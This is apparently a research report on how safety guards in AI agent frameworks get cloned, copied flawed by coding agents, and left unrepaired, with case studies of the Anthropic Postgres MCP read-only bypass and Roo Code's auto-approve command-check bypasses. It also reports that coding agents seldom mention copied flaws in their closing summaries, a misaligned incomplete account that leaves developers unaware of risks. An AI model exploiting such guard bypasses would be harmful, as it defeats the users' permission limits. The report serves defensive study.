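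The study covered instruction and settings files for coding agents, such as `CLAUDE.md` and Cursor's rule files, and workflow files for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code automatically. Of 30,581 files, 5,733 (18.75%) had an exact duplicate in another repository. Excluding groups of duplicates with fewer than two non-fork repositories left 3,075 files (10.1%). Forking may thus explain almost half of the exact duplicates, though fork information was missing for 1,020 repositories.

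The paper presents the 10.1% duplicate rate as evidence that agent configurations spread between projects, but 24,436 of the 30,581 files (80%) were GitHub Actions workflows. It does not give separate rates for workflows and agent files, so the number of duplicated agent files could be anywhere from zero to 3,075, half of the 6,145 in the sample.

According to the paper, 75.5% of clone pairs crossed organisational boundaries. A pair could be two identical files or two files with similar wording. The study measured similarity by comparing the sets of words in files *A* and *B*, with each word counted once:

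> J(*A*, *B*) = number of words in both files / number of words in either file

It treated files as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity was 0.80 or above. Jaccard similarity is a poor test of whether two guards are equivalent. Suppose a file has 100 different words, and its only "never" is in the rule "Never delete the backups." If a copy lacks only that word, the similarity is 99/100, or 0.99, although the rule in the copy is now "Delete the backups."

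Counting pairs also gives popular templates much more weight. A file that appears in *n* repositories produces *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a template in 100 repositories adds 4,950 pairs, while a file that someone pasted once adds one. The 75.5% includes forks too. Because the 10,008 repositories belonged to 9,357 organisations, almost any two repositories picked at random have different owners. 75.5% is therefore low, which suggests that organisations reuse their own files far more than chance would predict.

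The study found that 58% of the agent files had a single commit, which means that nobody had changed them since adding them. But half of the agent files were no more than about four months old, so many had had little time to change. The median agent file had one commit and the median workflow seven, but after adjusting for age the rates were closer, at 0.4 and 0.6 commits a month. The agent files came from 846 repositories, an average of seven each, so a few projects with large folders of instructions could strongly affect the 58% figure. The search was meant to select repositories with at least one agent file or workflow, but for unexplained reasons more than four in ten had neither.

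The duplicates may include few guards. Only 31 of the 6,145 agent files (0.5%) declared permission limits, such as a list of the tools an agent may use. Even if all 31 were copies, they would make up about 1% of the 3,075 duplicates. The paper presents this result as a rough indication because the program that searched for permissions also returned six false matches, which the author removed by hand. The program looked for permission settings, so it could miss safety rules written in ordinary English. The share of agent files with some kind of guard is probably higher than 0.5%, but the paper gives no estimate of it.

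### Instruction files in popular projects

A later census, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), covers a better-defined group of projects. It examined 22,854 non-fork GitHub repositories that had at least 1,000 stars on 16 October 2026, recent activity and one of 13 main programming languages. It checked each repository's top folder for `CLAUDE.md`, which Claude Code reads, and `AGENTS.md`, an open format for any coding agent.

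Zarzycki found `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` or both in 6,006 repositories (26.3%). The share rose with popularity, from 23.2% in the lowest tier to 59.6% among the 89 repositories with the most stars. Of the 2,388 repositories with both files, 1,540 have a `CLAUDE.md` that links to `AGENTS.md`, imports it or points to it. Zarzycki counted linked or imported text once so that one project's instructions under two names would not look like copying.

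By this count, copying between projects was uncommon. Of the instruction sets, 1.0% were near-duplicates of another owner's file, and 3.4% shared a paragraph word for word with files from at least two other owners. About half of that 3.4% also contained text from a generator or tool. One set of general guidelines for coding agents appeared in 32 projects.

Zarzycki found more signs of generated files than of copied ones. In 15.8% of the instruction sets, there were signs of an `/init` command, which has a coding agent draft the file for the user. The true share is probably higher, because while Claude Code's version writes a recognisable opening line, Codex's leaves only a typical set of headings, and other tools leave no signature. In 17.7% of the sets, including some of those with signs of `/init`, the commit that created the file carried a coding agent's signature, though that does not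 show which text the agent wrote.

Some development tools insert their own text into a project's instruction file. Zarzycki found such blocks in 93 instruction sets. The web framework Next.js, for example, inserts a warning that its programming interfaces may differ from those in the model's training data. These tools mark where their text begins and ends, so they could in principle find and update it later, but rules that developers paste from other projects have no such markers.

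The 10.1% from June and the 1.0% from October don't conflict because they measure very different things. Most files in the June study were workflows, and its sample included repositories with ten stars or fewer. Developers of popular projects may also be more likely to write their own instructions. Signs of `/init` appeared in 17.1% of instruction sets in the lowest popularity tier and 9.4% in the highest.

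The census could easily have missed copied guards because they are often short. It counted a shared paragraph only if the paragraph had at least 80 characters and appeared in the files of three owners. The rule "Never run npm publish." has 22 characters, so as a paragraph by itself it would not have been counted, however many projects had copied it.

Zarzycki also found that developers had edited 81.8% of the instruction sets after creating them, whereas 58% of the agent files in the June study had a single commit. But the samples differed: the projects in the census were popular and active, while the June study did not include `AGENTS.md` and drew most of its agent files from Claude configuration, including many kinds of file besides `CLAUDE.md`. Neither result is strong evidence of how well guards are maintained, since a developer can edit a file twenty times without looking at its safety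 rules.

At least one prohibition appeared in 77.8% of instruction sets. Many prohibitions, such as bans on trivial tests or on crediting an AI tool in commit messages, have nothing to do with harmful actions, so this figure is not an estimate of how many files contain guards.

The missing explanations may be a bigger problem for developers who copy a rule, because they can't tell which operating system, model or past accident it was written for, or when it has stopped being useful. The repositories gave no reason for 74.0% of their directives, and only 10.8% of repositories cited an incident or other evidence for any directive. Both figures are approximate because language models did the classification, and Zarzycki's check of 60 statements did not cover whether they gave reasons.

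### No count of cloned guards

No published study appears to have measured how many guards in agent frameworks are clones of one another, or how many of those clones were copied rather than written independently. The closest research compares designs. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found that their approaches to safety vary widely and concluded that no standard has emerged. Five of the agents run all commands inside Docker containers, which keep the commands away from the user's files. Others use configurable rules or ask for approval of particular kinds of command, and one has a second model review the first model's actions.

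This variety makes it unlikely that these agents took their whole safety design from a common source. It is weaker evidence against shared smaller pieces of code, because two agents with quite different designs can still contain the same denylist. A shared design doesn't prove copying either. The five agents that use containers may have chosen them independently, since Docker was available to all of them.

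## Coding agents as a source of copies

A coding agent can produce a clone without anyone forking, pasting or installing existing code. It reads the code near where it is working, follows the pattern there and writes its own variant. The variant appears in the project's history as new code, and no commit links it to the code the agent followed.

### Copying without pasting

Suppose an agent framework has a tool that saves files, and a developer asks a coding agent to add one that deletes them. The agent opens the file with the existing tool and adds a second function below it:

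```
# Existing tool
def save_file(path, text):
    if not normalize(path).startswith("/work/"):
        refuse(path)
    write(path, text)

# New tool, written by a coding agent
def delete_file(target):
    if not normalize(target).startswith("/work/"):
        refuse(target)
    remove(target)
```

The two checks differ only in a variable name. If a maintainer later finds that the first check doesn't handle linked folders and fixes it, the second still has the flaw. The commit that added the second check probably has a message like "Add delete tool", which gives the maintainer no reason to look there.

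*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely agents follow existing code. It had four agents add a function to a small web application. Each task had two equally correct solutions, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. Without examples to follow, the agents chose the same solution in 359 of 360 trials. When all six existing functions used the other solution, the agents switched to it, also in 359 of 360 trials. The prompt in the second set of trials told the agents to follow the existing conventions, so they may switch less often without that instruction.

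The location of the examples mattered more than their number. The application handled tasks and projects, and the agents had to add a function for tasks. They adopted a solution in 96% of trials when three examples of it were in the task files, but in only 4% when the three examples were in the project files, because the task files then showed the opposite.

Agents also rewrite functions they could call instead. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 75 series of five tasks in five Python libraries, with each task building on the last. It counted a function as rewritten if the agent did not call it but called at least 80% of the functions it relies on. The share of series containing a rewritten function rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth. The share of tests passed barely changed, so ordinary testing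 would not have revealed the duplication.

The agents had seen most of the code they duplicated. They read at least 98.9% of the relevant functions that they had written in earlier tasks, but called only 67 to 86% of them, depending on the model and the software running it. When Ma and colleagues put the full source of one model's earlier work into the prompt, the model called 29% of the relevant functions, compared with 68% when the prompt listed only their names and what they did. Only the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which may explain part of the difference. The count of rewritten functions left out any that call fewer than three others, so it would have missed a check as short as the one above.

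### The ETH Zurich experiments

Copying a pattern is harmless if the pattern is sound. In November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published the first experiments on whether coding agents also copy security flaws from the code around them (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*). The researchers kept each task the same and changed only the security of the existing code.

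In the first experiment, agents wrote 96 web applications, from 24 specifications in four programming languages. The project folder contained either no other applications, up to five secure ones or up to five insecure ones. The new application did not depend on these neighbours, and the prompt did not mention them. Each neighbour shared at least one possible class of flaw with the new application, such as letting users read files outside a permitted folder. The researchers tested whether each finished application worked and then ran attacks against it. Their measure can be written as

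> secure pass rate = results that pass all functional and security tests / all results

An application can pass these tests and still have a flaw they don't cover, so the true rate may be lower. The table shows how many percentage points neighbours raised or lowered the rate, compared with having no neighbours.

| Agent's model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
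| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | about +2.8 | about 4.9 |
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

The values marked "about" are calculated from the paper's averages and gaps. The paper writes all of these differences with a percent sign, but they are percentage points, so a fall of 3.4 points would take a rate of 60.0% to 56.6%.

Secure neighbours helped slightly more than insecure ones hurt, although nobody had told the agents to learn from them. However, each agent produced only 288 results per condition. If those results are treated as independent, chance alone could move one agent's rate by up to about 8 points, so none of the three falls would be convincing by itself. The average gap of 7.8 points is more reliable because it is based on 864 results per condition.

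The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the smart-card library OpenSC. For each task, Sun and colleagues removed a piece of code that had once contained a memory-safety flaw, which lets a program read or write memory it should not touch, and asked an agent to replace it. The two tasks in each pair differed in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. A result passed if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old flaw no longer did so. This test of correctness is weaker than the one in the first experiment, since code can compile but not work correctly.

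With insecure code nearby, all five models had secure pass rates 25 to 49 percentage points lower than with secure code nearby, and the average gap was 35.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. In one OpenSC task, it read a file containing code much like the code it had to write. Its own code included a bounds check, which prevents writing past the end of a memory area, when that file had one, but not when the researchers had removed it.

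The 35.4 points are the difference between good and bad surrounding code, because the C and C++ tasks had no version without related code. The comparable figure for web applications is 7.8, not the 3.4 from the first experiment. Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap was larger for C and C++ because agents had to use the surrounding code to do the task. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in language and type of flaw. The researchers also picked C and C++ tasks whose projects contained similar code. Only 253 of the 804 candidates they searched had any, so the average effect over all programming tasks is probably much smaller.

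The agents seem to have copied particular patterns, not a general standard of care. When the neighbours' flaws were of kinds that could not occur in the new application, its security changed little and in no consistent direction. General code quality also made little difference to results in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026), which did not measure security. In 660 trials on matched tidy and untidy projects, Claude Code completed its tasks equally often in both, although it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) in the tidy ones.

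### What instructions changed

Many projects tell coding agents to follow the existing style. In the ETH Zurich experiments, this instruction strengthened the effects of both secure and insecure surrounding code. For GLM 5.3, the drop caused by insecure surrounding code doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points, while secure surrounding code helped all three agents more than it did without the instruction. In the C and C++ tasks, the gap between results with secure and insecure surrounding code grew to 39–55 points.

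In the web applications, a warning not to carry over bugs from existing code brought Claude Opus 5 back to its level without neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Secure neighbours also helped less with this warning than with the instruction to follow the existing style. The warning apparently made agents rely less on all existing code, without helping them tell good code from bad.

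A general reminder to follow security best practices substantially raised the secure pass rate for web applications written with no other code nearby. It also helped in the C and C++ tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol reached 100% with secure code nearby but only 68% with insecure code. Across all five models, the gap between secure and insecure nearby code was still 11 to 32 points with either the warning or the reminder.

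Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main cause. The researchers took flawed C and C++ results from three of the models and, in separate continuations of the conversation, asked the agent whether its code contained any bugs and why it had written the code that way.

| Agent's answer | GPT-6 Astra | GLM 5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the specific flaw on review | 75.8% | 69.7% | 64.2% | 69.9% |
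| Said it had followed similarly flawed code | 78.8% | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |

General warnings and unrelated bugs did not count as naming the flaw. The researchers asked these questions only about flawed code, so the figures do not measure how often agents would report bugs in sound code. Agents' explanations of their choices may also be plausible stories made up afterwards, but here they agree with the experiment, which had already shown that changing the surrounding code changes the result.

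The models rarely warned about the flaw when they were not asked for a review. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in its closing message in 11.8% of the flawed results, Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three models never did. A developer who reads only the agent's summary will therefore rarely learn that the agent has copied a flaw.

Some copying may also come from a model's training data. The researchers could read the reasoning of only one model, GLM 5.3. In 64% of its C and C++ runs, that reasoning included claims to recall the project's original code. The researchers could not check whether those claims were accurate. If they were, an agent could reproduce an old version of a function that no longer exists anywhere in the project.

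### A study that found no effect

An earlier study came to the opposite conclusion. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, December 2025), a survey with experiments, tested six models on 200 functions from C and C++ projects. Each model saw the flawed and repaired versions of every function separately and wrote a new function after each. A language model then judged whether the new function had the same kind of flaw.

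On average, the judge found the flaw in 48.7% of new functions written after a flawed example and 45.4% of those written after a repaired one. All six models produced the flaw more often after the flawed example, by 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of them. Wu and colleagues concluded that models do not learn vulnerabilities from examples in their context.

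With 200 functions per condition, however, the margin of error for one model is about ±10 points, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the 7.8-point gap for web applications. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. Per model, an average of 47.8 functions had the flaw only after the flawed example and 31.2 only after the repaired one, which would imply a difference of about 8 points instead of 3.3. The two studies' results may therefore be compatible for web applications, but they conflict for C and C++, where the smallest gap in the ETH Zurich results was 25 points.

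Differences between the tasks may explain much of this. In their main prompt, Wu and colleagues required the model to write a different function from the example, for a different problem in a different domain. The example's flaw may not have been possible in the new function, and the ETH Zurich experiments showed little effect in such cases. However, three other prompts gave similar results, including one in which Wu and colleagues told the model to imitate the example's error handling and input validation exactly. Even with those prompts, though, the model chose what to write, whereas the ETH Zurich agents had to fill a gap where the flaw was known to be possible.

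The method of judging could also hide an effect. If the judge makes the same kinds of error in both conditions,

> measured gap = true gap × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of flawed functions that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound functions that it flags. For example, if the hit rate were 70% and the false-alarm rate 40%, a true gap of 11 points would appear as 3.3 points. The judge's actual rates are unknown, but in a related test from the same paper, language models scored only 0.61 to 0.66 at detecting vulnerable functions, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by running the code.

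Newer models might imitate their surroundings more. The two studies tested no models in common, so their results cannot rule this out. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Sun and colleagues cite earlier research in which secure or vulnerable examples changed the security of code from GitHub Copilot, an older completion tool. They also cite *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) as evidence that insecure patterns in a developer's editor can carry over into the editor's suggested edits. Neither case requires an agent that explores a project by itself. Differences in the task and the judging explain the disagreement better than the age of the models, though running the older models on the C and C++ tasks would test this directly.

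### Clones in agents' pull requests

Experiments show what agents do with prepared code, but not how many clones end up in real projects. Pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review and merge, provide evidence on that. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code.

*An Empirical Study of Code Clone Genealogies in Human–AI Collaborative Development* (Sousa, Uchoa and colleagues, 2026) used this collection to study six projects in which people and agents each contributed roughly half of the 989 merged pull requests. It followed 350 clone lineages, each the history of one group of clones through successive versions of a project.

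| | Lineages that people introduced | Lineages that agents introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 300 (85.7%) | 50 (14.3%) |
| Still present at the end | 240 (80%) | 38 (76%) |
| Changes to the cloned code by people | 125 of 206 | 33 of 37 |
| Changes to the cloned code by agents | 81 of 206 | 4 of 37 |

Clones created by agents lasted about as long as clones created by people, and people made nearly all the later changes to the agents' clones. But one project, the Python notebook marimo, accounted for 37 of the 50 agent lineages and 30 of the 33 changes people made to them. The other five projects together had only four changes to agents' clones, too few to show who usually maintains them.

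The split of clones between people and agents is also uncertain, because Sousa and colleagues examined the projects only at the 989 merged pull requests and skipped the commits in between. A clone added in one of those commits was attributed to whoever made the next pull request in the series.

In the same collection, *A Study on Code Clone Lifecycles in Pull Requests* (Uchoa, Sousa and colleagues, 2026) found new clones in 497 of 7,851 merged pull requests from agents, or about 6%. The researchers checked a sample by hand and classified 29% of the true clones as exact, 25% as renamed and 46% as edited. The renamed share was higher than earlier research had reported for code written by people. Clones that appeared in more than one commit of a pull request usually remained in the merged version, so reviewers often missed or accepted them.

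Agents appear less prone to duplication in these figures than in the task series of Ma and colleagues. One likely reason is that both pull request studies used a detector that compares the text of functions with at least six lines. If an agent rewrites a function with different code, as in a type 4 clone, the detector will probably miss it.

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases by comparing what functions do. For each pull request, a model was used to find the new function most similar in meaning to one already in the project. The average similarity was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, where 1 means practically identical. Both averages are low, so most pull requests from either group can't have contained a near-duplicate. The comparison covered 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI, which is itself an agent framework. Coding agents therefore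 already contribute to the kind of software this report covers, but the paper does not report whether any of the similar functions were guards.

### From ordinary code to guards

None of these studies used an agent's guards as the code to copy, so their consequences for guards are inferred. The best-supported inference concerns path checks. In a further test with web applications, Sun and colleagues introduced one class of flaw at a time into the neighbours. Access to files outside the permitted folder was among the three classes that increased most in the new applications. The check meant to prevent this flaw does the same job as the path check in an agent's file tool. A coding agent that adds a file tool to a framework will therefore probably give it a check like the one in the nearest existing tool, including any flaw.

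The same reasoning applies to missing guards. In the OpenSC example the agent copied an omission, and a new tool based on one without an approval prompt could easily lack a prompt too. Dai and colleagues found that most agent projects give the model several routes to similar authority, which creates many opportunities for this. How often it happens is unknown, and neither the 3.4-point nor the 35.4-point figure estimates it.

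Guards that depend on their surroundings may be harder for an agent to judge than the flaws in these experiments. A missing bounds check is visible in the code, and agents named such flaws in about 70% of reviews. A Linux path check copied into a Windows tool has no visible mistake, so an agent would have to know where the tool will run to spot the problem. A review by the same agent would probably catch fewer of these errors.

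If the existing file tool has a sound check, a coding agent is more likely to write a sound one for the next tool, even if nobody asks it to. Maintainers therefore gain more by fixing a faulty check before they give the agent its task than by fixing it afterward, when there may be two checks to fix.

A written rule may work better still. When all existing code did the opposite of what they wanted, Zhu and colleagues got the desired result in 59 of 60 trials with a rule that stated its priority over existing code, and in 38 of 60 with only an example. In four open-source projects, a rule in the agent's instruction file raised successes from 0 to 117 out of 120. Those rules concerned style, but each named one specific choice, unlike the general security reminders in the ETH Zurich experiments. A rule such as "every new file tool must call `may_write`" is equally specific. If the agent followed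 it as reliably as it followed the style rules, the project would have one shared check instead of another copy.

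## When a fix does not reach the copies

Fixing a faulty check before a coding agent imitates it prevents new copies of the fault, but existing copies still need the fix. The upstream maintainers have to correct their source code and publish a new version, and then the owner of each copy has to notice the change and adopt it. The process can stop at any of these steps, as it did for some of the servers in the ShadowMQ case. Anthropic's reference MCP server for Postgres, a widely used database, is the best-documented example involving a guard, because almost every step has a date in public records.

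### One statement per request

Anthropic published the server in November 2024 as a demonstration of how to connect an agent to a database. Its guard is a read-only transaction. In outline, the server handled each query like this:

```
connection = pool.take()
connection.run("BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY")
answer = connection.run(query)        # text from the agent
connection.run("ROLLBACK")
pool.give_back(connection)
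```

The guard worked only if the server controlled the transaction from start to finish, which required each request to hold a single statement. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reports that the library that passed queries to Postgres accepted several statements at once, and that nothing in the server limited a request to one. The guard handled single statements correctly, but a request with several could have effects outside the transaction.

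The server also returned each connection to a shared pool, so a setting changed by one request could affect the next, which might come from a different user. Datadog Security Labs recommends using a database account with restricted privileges in any case. This would prevent unauthorised changes to the data even if the transaction failed, but would not stop requests from affecting each other through the pool.

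The repair changed only a few lines:

```
answer = connection.run_prepared(query)   # accepts one statement only
...
connection.close()                        # no reuse by the next request
```

Postgres accepts only one SQL statement in each prepared statement, so the code now enforces the limit its authors had assumed. Closing the connection after each request removes the second problem.

### Three outcomes for one flaw

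The flaw was present in the first version, which Anthropic released on 19 November 2024. Eight days later, a security researcher reported it through HackerOne, a service for reporting flaws to companies. The last published version, 0.6.2, still had the flaw when it came out a week later, on 4 December, according to registry data from ecosyste.ms. Datadog's engineers found the flaw independently and reported it with a patch on 1 April 2025. On 9 April they sent the patch to Zed Industries, which maintained a public fork of the server.

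| Copy | Repair | Days after first report (27 November 2024) | Days after Datadog's report (1 April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zed's fork | 9 April 2025 | 133 | 8 |
| Anthropic's source code | 29 May 2025 | 183 | 58 |
| Anthropic's published package | None | No end date | No end date |

The fork had the fix 50 days before the original did. Zed released its fixed version the day it received the patch, so its lag was zero counted from that day, and eight or 133 days counted from earlier starting dates. Zero is the fairest measure of Zed's own speed, but 133 days is a better measure of how long its users were at risk from an already reported flaw.

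Anthropic had a patch for 58 days before it fixed the source code, while Zed applied a patch from the same engineers within a day. The difficulty of the repair therefore can't explain much of the delay. Anthropic archived the demonstration server on the same day as the fix, so it may have given the server low priority.

Because of the archiving, the fixed source code was never released as a new version of the package. Developers who installed the package by name therefore still got the flawed code, even though the archived source contained the fix after 29 May. They could have confirmed that upstream had fixed the problem and still have been running the flawed version.

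### Downloads after the warning

Anthropic marked the package as deprecated, meaning developers should stop using it, on 10 July 2025. In August, Datadog Security Labs counted about 21,000 downloads a week. Socket's 2026 package page, *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres*, lists 61,057 a week. Pauly, in *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs*, reports 100,059 downloads in November 2025 and 312,391 (about 73,000 a week) in one month of spring 2026. Weekly downloads of the unrepaired package had roughly tripled since Datadog published the flaw.

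These counts are a poor measure of how many people are at risk, because automated builds can download the same package many times. Pauly sells a competing product but makes much the same point, attributing the total to a mix of demonstrations, automated builds, new projects and a growing group of teams with real data. That last group matters most here, but its size is unknown.

Pauly suggests that many users never see the warning, because it is on the archived repository, not the package's own page. The registry lists the package as deprecated, and npm, the tool that installs it, normally prints a notice for deprecated packages. But in the standard setup, a desktop app runs the install command, so users may never look at the output. Socket's page still describes the package as providing read-only access.

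Even a critical reader can believe the broken guard works. Pauly lists many faults in the server, including missing time limits and no way to hide sensitive columns. But Pauly also states that the read-only transaction stops writes, which Datadog Security Labs had disproved months earlier.

According to Pkg Stats' *pg-ro-mcp*, the developer of that fork started from version 0.6.2, added prepared statements to address the flaw and cited Datadog's findings. Pkg Stats' *@auphansoftware/server-postgres* describes another fork, which adds an optional write mode. Its documentation repeats the promise that queries run in a read-only transaction and does not mention the repair, though the code may contain it. Its npm instructions name Anthropic's original package, so anyone who follows them installs the unrepaired original instead of the fork.

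### A demonstration with 5,000 copies

Anthropic's reference server for SQLite, a small database that keeps its data in one file, had a related flaw in that it put untrusted text directly into database statements. The flaw is in ordinary query code, but other guards can depend on it. In an example from Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, a support agent trusts the tickets stored in its database, so an attacker who can write to the database can also give the agent instructions.

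Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June 2025, 13 days after Anthropic archived the server. Anthropic replied that the code was an archived demonstration and that the report was out of scope. It planned no patch, so the owners of copies had no upstream fix to adopt.

People had forked or copied the code more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it. Trend Micro concludes that thousands of agents now contain the flaw and that many of them are probably in production. The number is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic kept its reference servers in one repository and GitHub counts forks of whole repositories. Many of the 5,000 copies were probably made by people who wanted a different server or never ran any of the servers. But most of those forks would also contain the Postgres server as it was before the repair.

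Trend Micro acknowledges that Anthropic had clearly labelled the SQLite server as a reference implementation, not intended for production. The label in effect limits the code to settings where a failure would do little harm. That limit is reasonable for a demonstration, but a developer who copies one source file can easily leave the label behind. Pauly adds that Anthropic refers users to its maintained servers, none of which replaces the archived ones.

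Moving to a maintained server does not rule out similar flaws. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a separate Postgres server whose read-only check had two flaws. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) announced the first on 4 September, and AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) announced the second five days later. (A CVE number publicly identifies one known flaw.) Users can at least install version 1.1.7, which fixes both. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) records a flaw in the restricted mode of another alternative, Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0.

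The same kind of failure may be common. Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL* reports that in July 2026 the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand found that read-only modes failed in 14 database servers, in three patterns. Draxlr's account is secondhand and misdates Datadog's study by eight months, so its details may be unreliable. If the count is right, copying could explain some of the failures, but developers could also have made the same mistaken assumptions independently.

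### How quickly MCP servers get repaired

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on repairs. It draws on 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source MCP servers, collected from a public database and GitHub reports up to February 2026. Of these vulnerabilities, 43 let untrusted input reach a sensitive operation such as a shell command, a file path or a database query. The study does not separate flaws in guards from other flaws, and it covers original servers, not copies.

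| Response | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Repaired, with high priority | 33 (62.3%) |
| Repaired, with low priority | 8 (15.1%) |
| Maintainers replied but made no repair | 9 (17.0%) |
| No response | 3 (5.7%) |

Repairs took an average of 37.3 days. The unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended, so their final lag will be longer. If the two averages apply to the 41 repaired and 12 unrepaired cases, the overall average lag is at least about 50 days.

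Shi and colleagues measured the lag from the first public report of a flaw to the change in the source code, which can make the lag look shorter than it was. Researchers often report a flaw privately and publish it only after the maintainers have had time to respond. Datadog published its account of the Postgres flaw 84 days after the source fix, so measuring from that account would show no lag, although the first researcher had reported the flaw 183 days before the fix. Because the measurement stops at the source fix, it would also count the Postgres server as repaired on 29 May 2025, even though the package was still unrepaired.

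The responses are much better than the few replies that Verdi and colleagues got when they reported flawed Stack Overflow code to GitHub projects. Part of the difference probably comes from how the projects were selected. Shi and colleagues found many of their cases through security advisories and popular repositories, where somebody is usually paying attention. A little-known project with one pasted function is more like the projects in the earlier study.

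Four of the 41 repaired vulnerabilities (9.8%) were still exploitable. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 23%. A developer who carefully copies an upstream fix may therefore still have a flawed guard.

In one of the study's examples, the guard was weak from the start. Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain text, could be made to fetch pages from private network addresses. Its maintainer added a check on the address, but a user pointed out that the check was minimal and had in effect inherited the upstream project's weaknesses. The fix therefore brought known problems with it, which can happen even when a copy is fully up to date.

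The average repair changed 203.6 lines of code in 3.3 files. Shi and colleagues infer that fixes are not usually small, but an average can't establish that, because a few large rewrites could raise it. The Postgres repair was tiny. A large repair matters for a copy mainly because the code around the copied part may differ from the original, and the upstream changes may not fit.

### What a copy of Roo Code would lack

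Roo Code was an open-source coding agent that ran inside Visual Studio Code. It began as a fork of another agent, Cline, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Roo Code Is Shutting Down*. By May 2026, it had about 3,300 forks of its own. Users could let it run selected commands without asking. Its approval check compared the beginning of each proposed command with an allowlist and passed approved text to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands.

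This guard works only if the check splits the text into commands exactly as the shell does. Shells offer many ways to combine commands, and these vary between shells. If the check parses any of them incorrectly, it can let through a command the user never allowed. The feature was off by default, which limits how many users its flaws could affect.

Public records from 2025 list five flaws in the check or its settings, and the version that fixed each one. Version 3.23.19 corrected the handling of line breaks (Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-54377*). Version 3.25.5 fixed the handling of shell operators, the symbols that join commands (INCIBE's *CVE-2025-57771*, 2025). Version 3.26.0 fixed two flaws. One involved expansion, in which the shell replaces part of a command with other text before running it (OSV's *CVE-2025-58370*, 2025). The other was an unsafe entry in the default allowlist,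 a command whose effects depend on the project it runs in (GCVE's *CVE-2025-58374*, 2025). Version 3.26.7 fixed a validation error related to zsh, the usual shell on macOS (OSV's *CVE-2025-65946*, 2025).

Someone who copied the check and never updated it would lack the following repairs:

| Version copied | Missing repairs |
|---|---|
| 3.23.18 or earlier | Line breaks, operators, expansion, default allowlist, zsh |
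| 3.23.19 | Operators, expansion, default allowlist, zsh |
| 3.25.5 | Expansion, default allowlist, zsh |
| 3.26.0 | Zsh |
| 3.26.7 or later | None of these five |

The table assumes that the developer copied the default allowlist along with the code. A project with its own list could avoid that flaw or have added an equally unsafe entry. The records give the dates of the public notices, not the releases, so they don't show how long Roo Code itself took to release a fix.

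Copies of later versions have a different problem, because the original project is no longer supported. On 20 April 2026, Roo Code (2026) announced that support would end on 15 May, and the team archived the repository that day. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63108* (2026), dated 20 July, recorded another flaw in the approval check, affecting versions through 3.54.0. The flaw involves nested expansions, so it is similar to the one fixed in 3.26.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-63108 Detail* labels it "Unsupported When Assigned", meaning that support had ended before the flaw received its CVE number.

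Two more records followed on 8 September, both for versions through 3.54.0. Lutra Security's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch* (2026) describes a mismatch between where the check ends a word and where the shell does. Lutra Security's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Command Pipe Operator* (2026) describes an operator missing from the check's list. CraftedSignal lists another flaw, in the handling of redirection, for the same versions. "Through 3.54.0" does not necessarily mean someone tested every earlier version, so an old copy may have only some of these four flaws.

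None of them is likely to get an upstream fix. Rapid7 quotes the team as saying "we don't encourage anyone to use it" when asked about other flaws in the program. Yet the final extension was still available in Microsoft's marketplace after the shutdown, according to *Roo Code shut down. The team is building Roomote* by Kilo, which makes a competing agent.

A copy taken from version 3.54.0 can match the latest upstream code exactly and still have all four flaws, so a check against upstream would show it as up to date. Once the upstream project has closed, its latest version reflects only what the maintainers knew when they stopped work on it.

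### Roo Code's relatives

Another Roo Code record raises the question of whether related agents have the same check. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-30307* describes Roo Code but partway through calls it "Syntx", the name of a different coding agent. Syntx has its own record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-30305* (2026), published on 30 March, and the two descriptions are almost identical.

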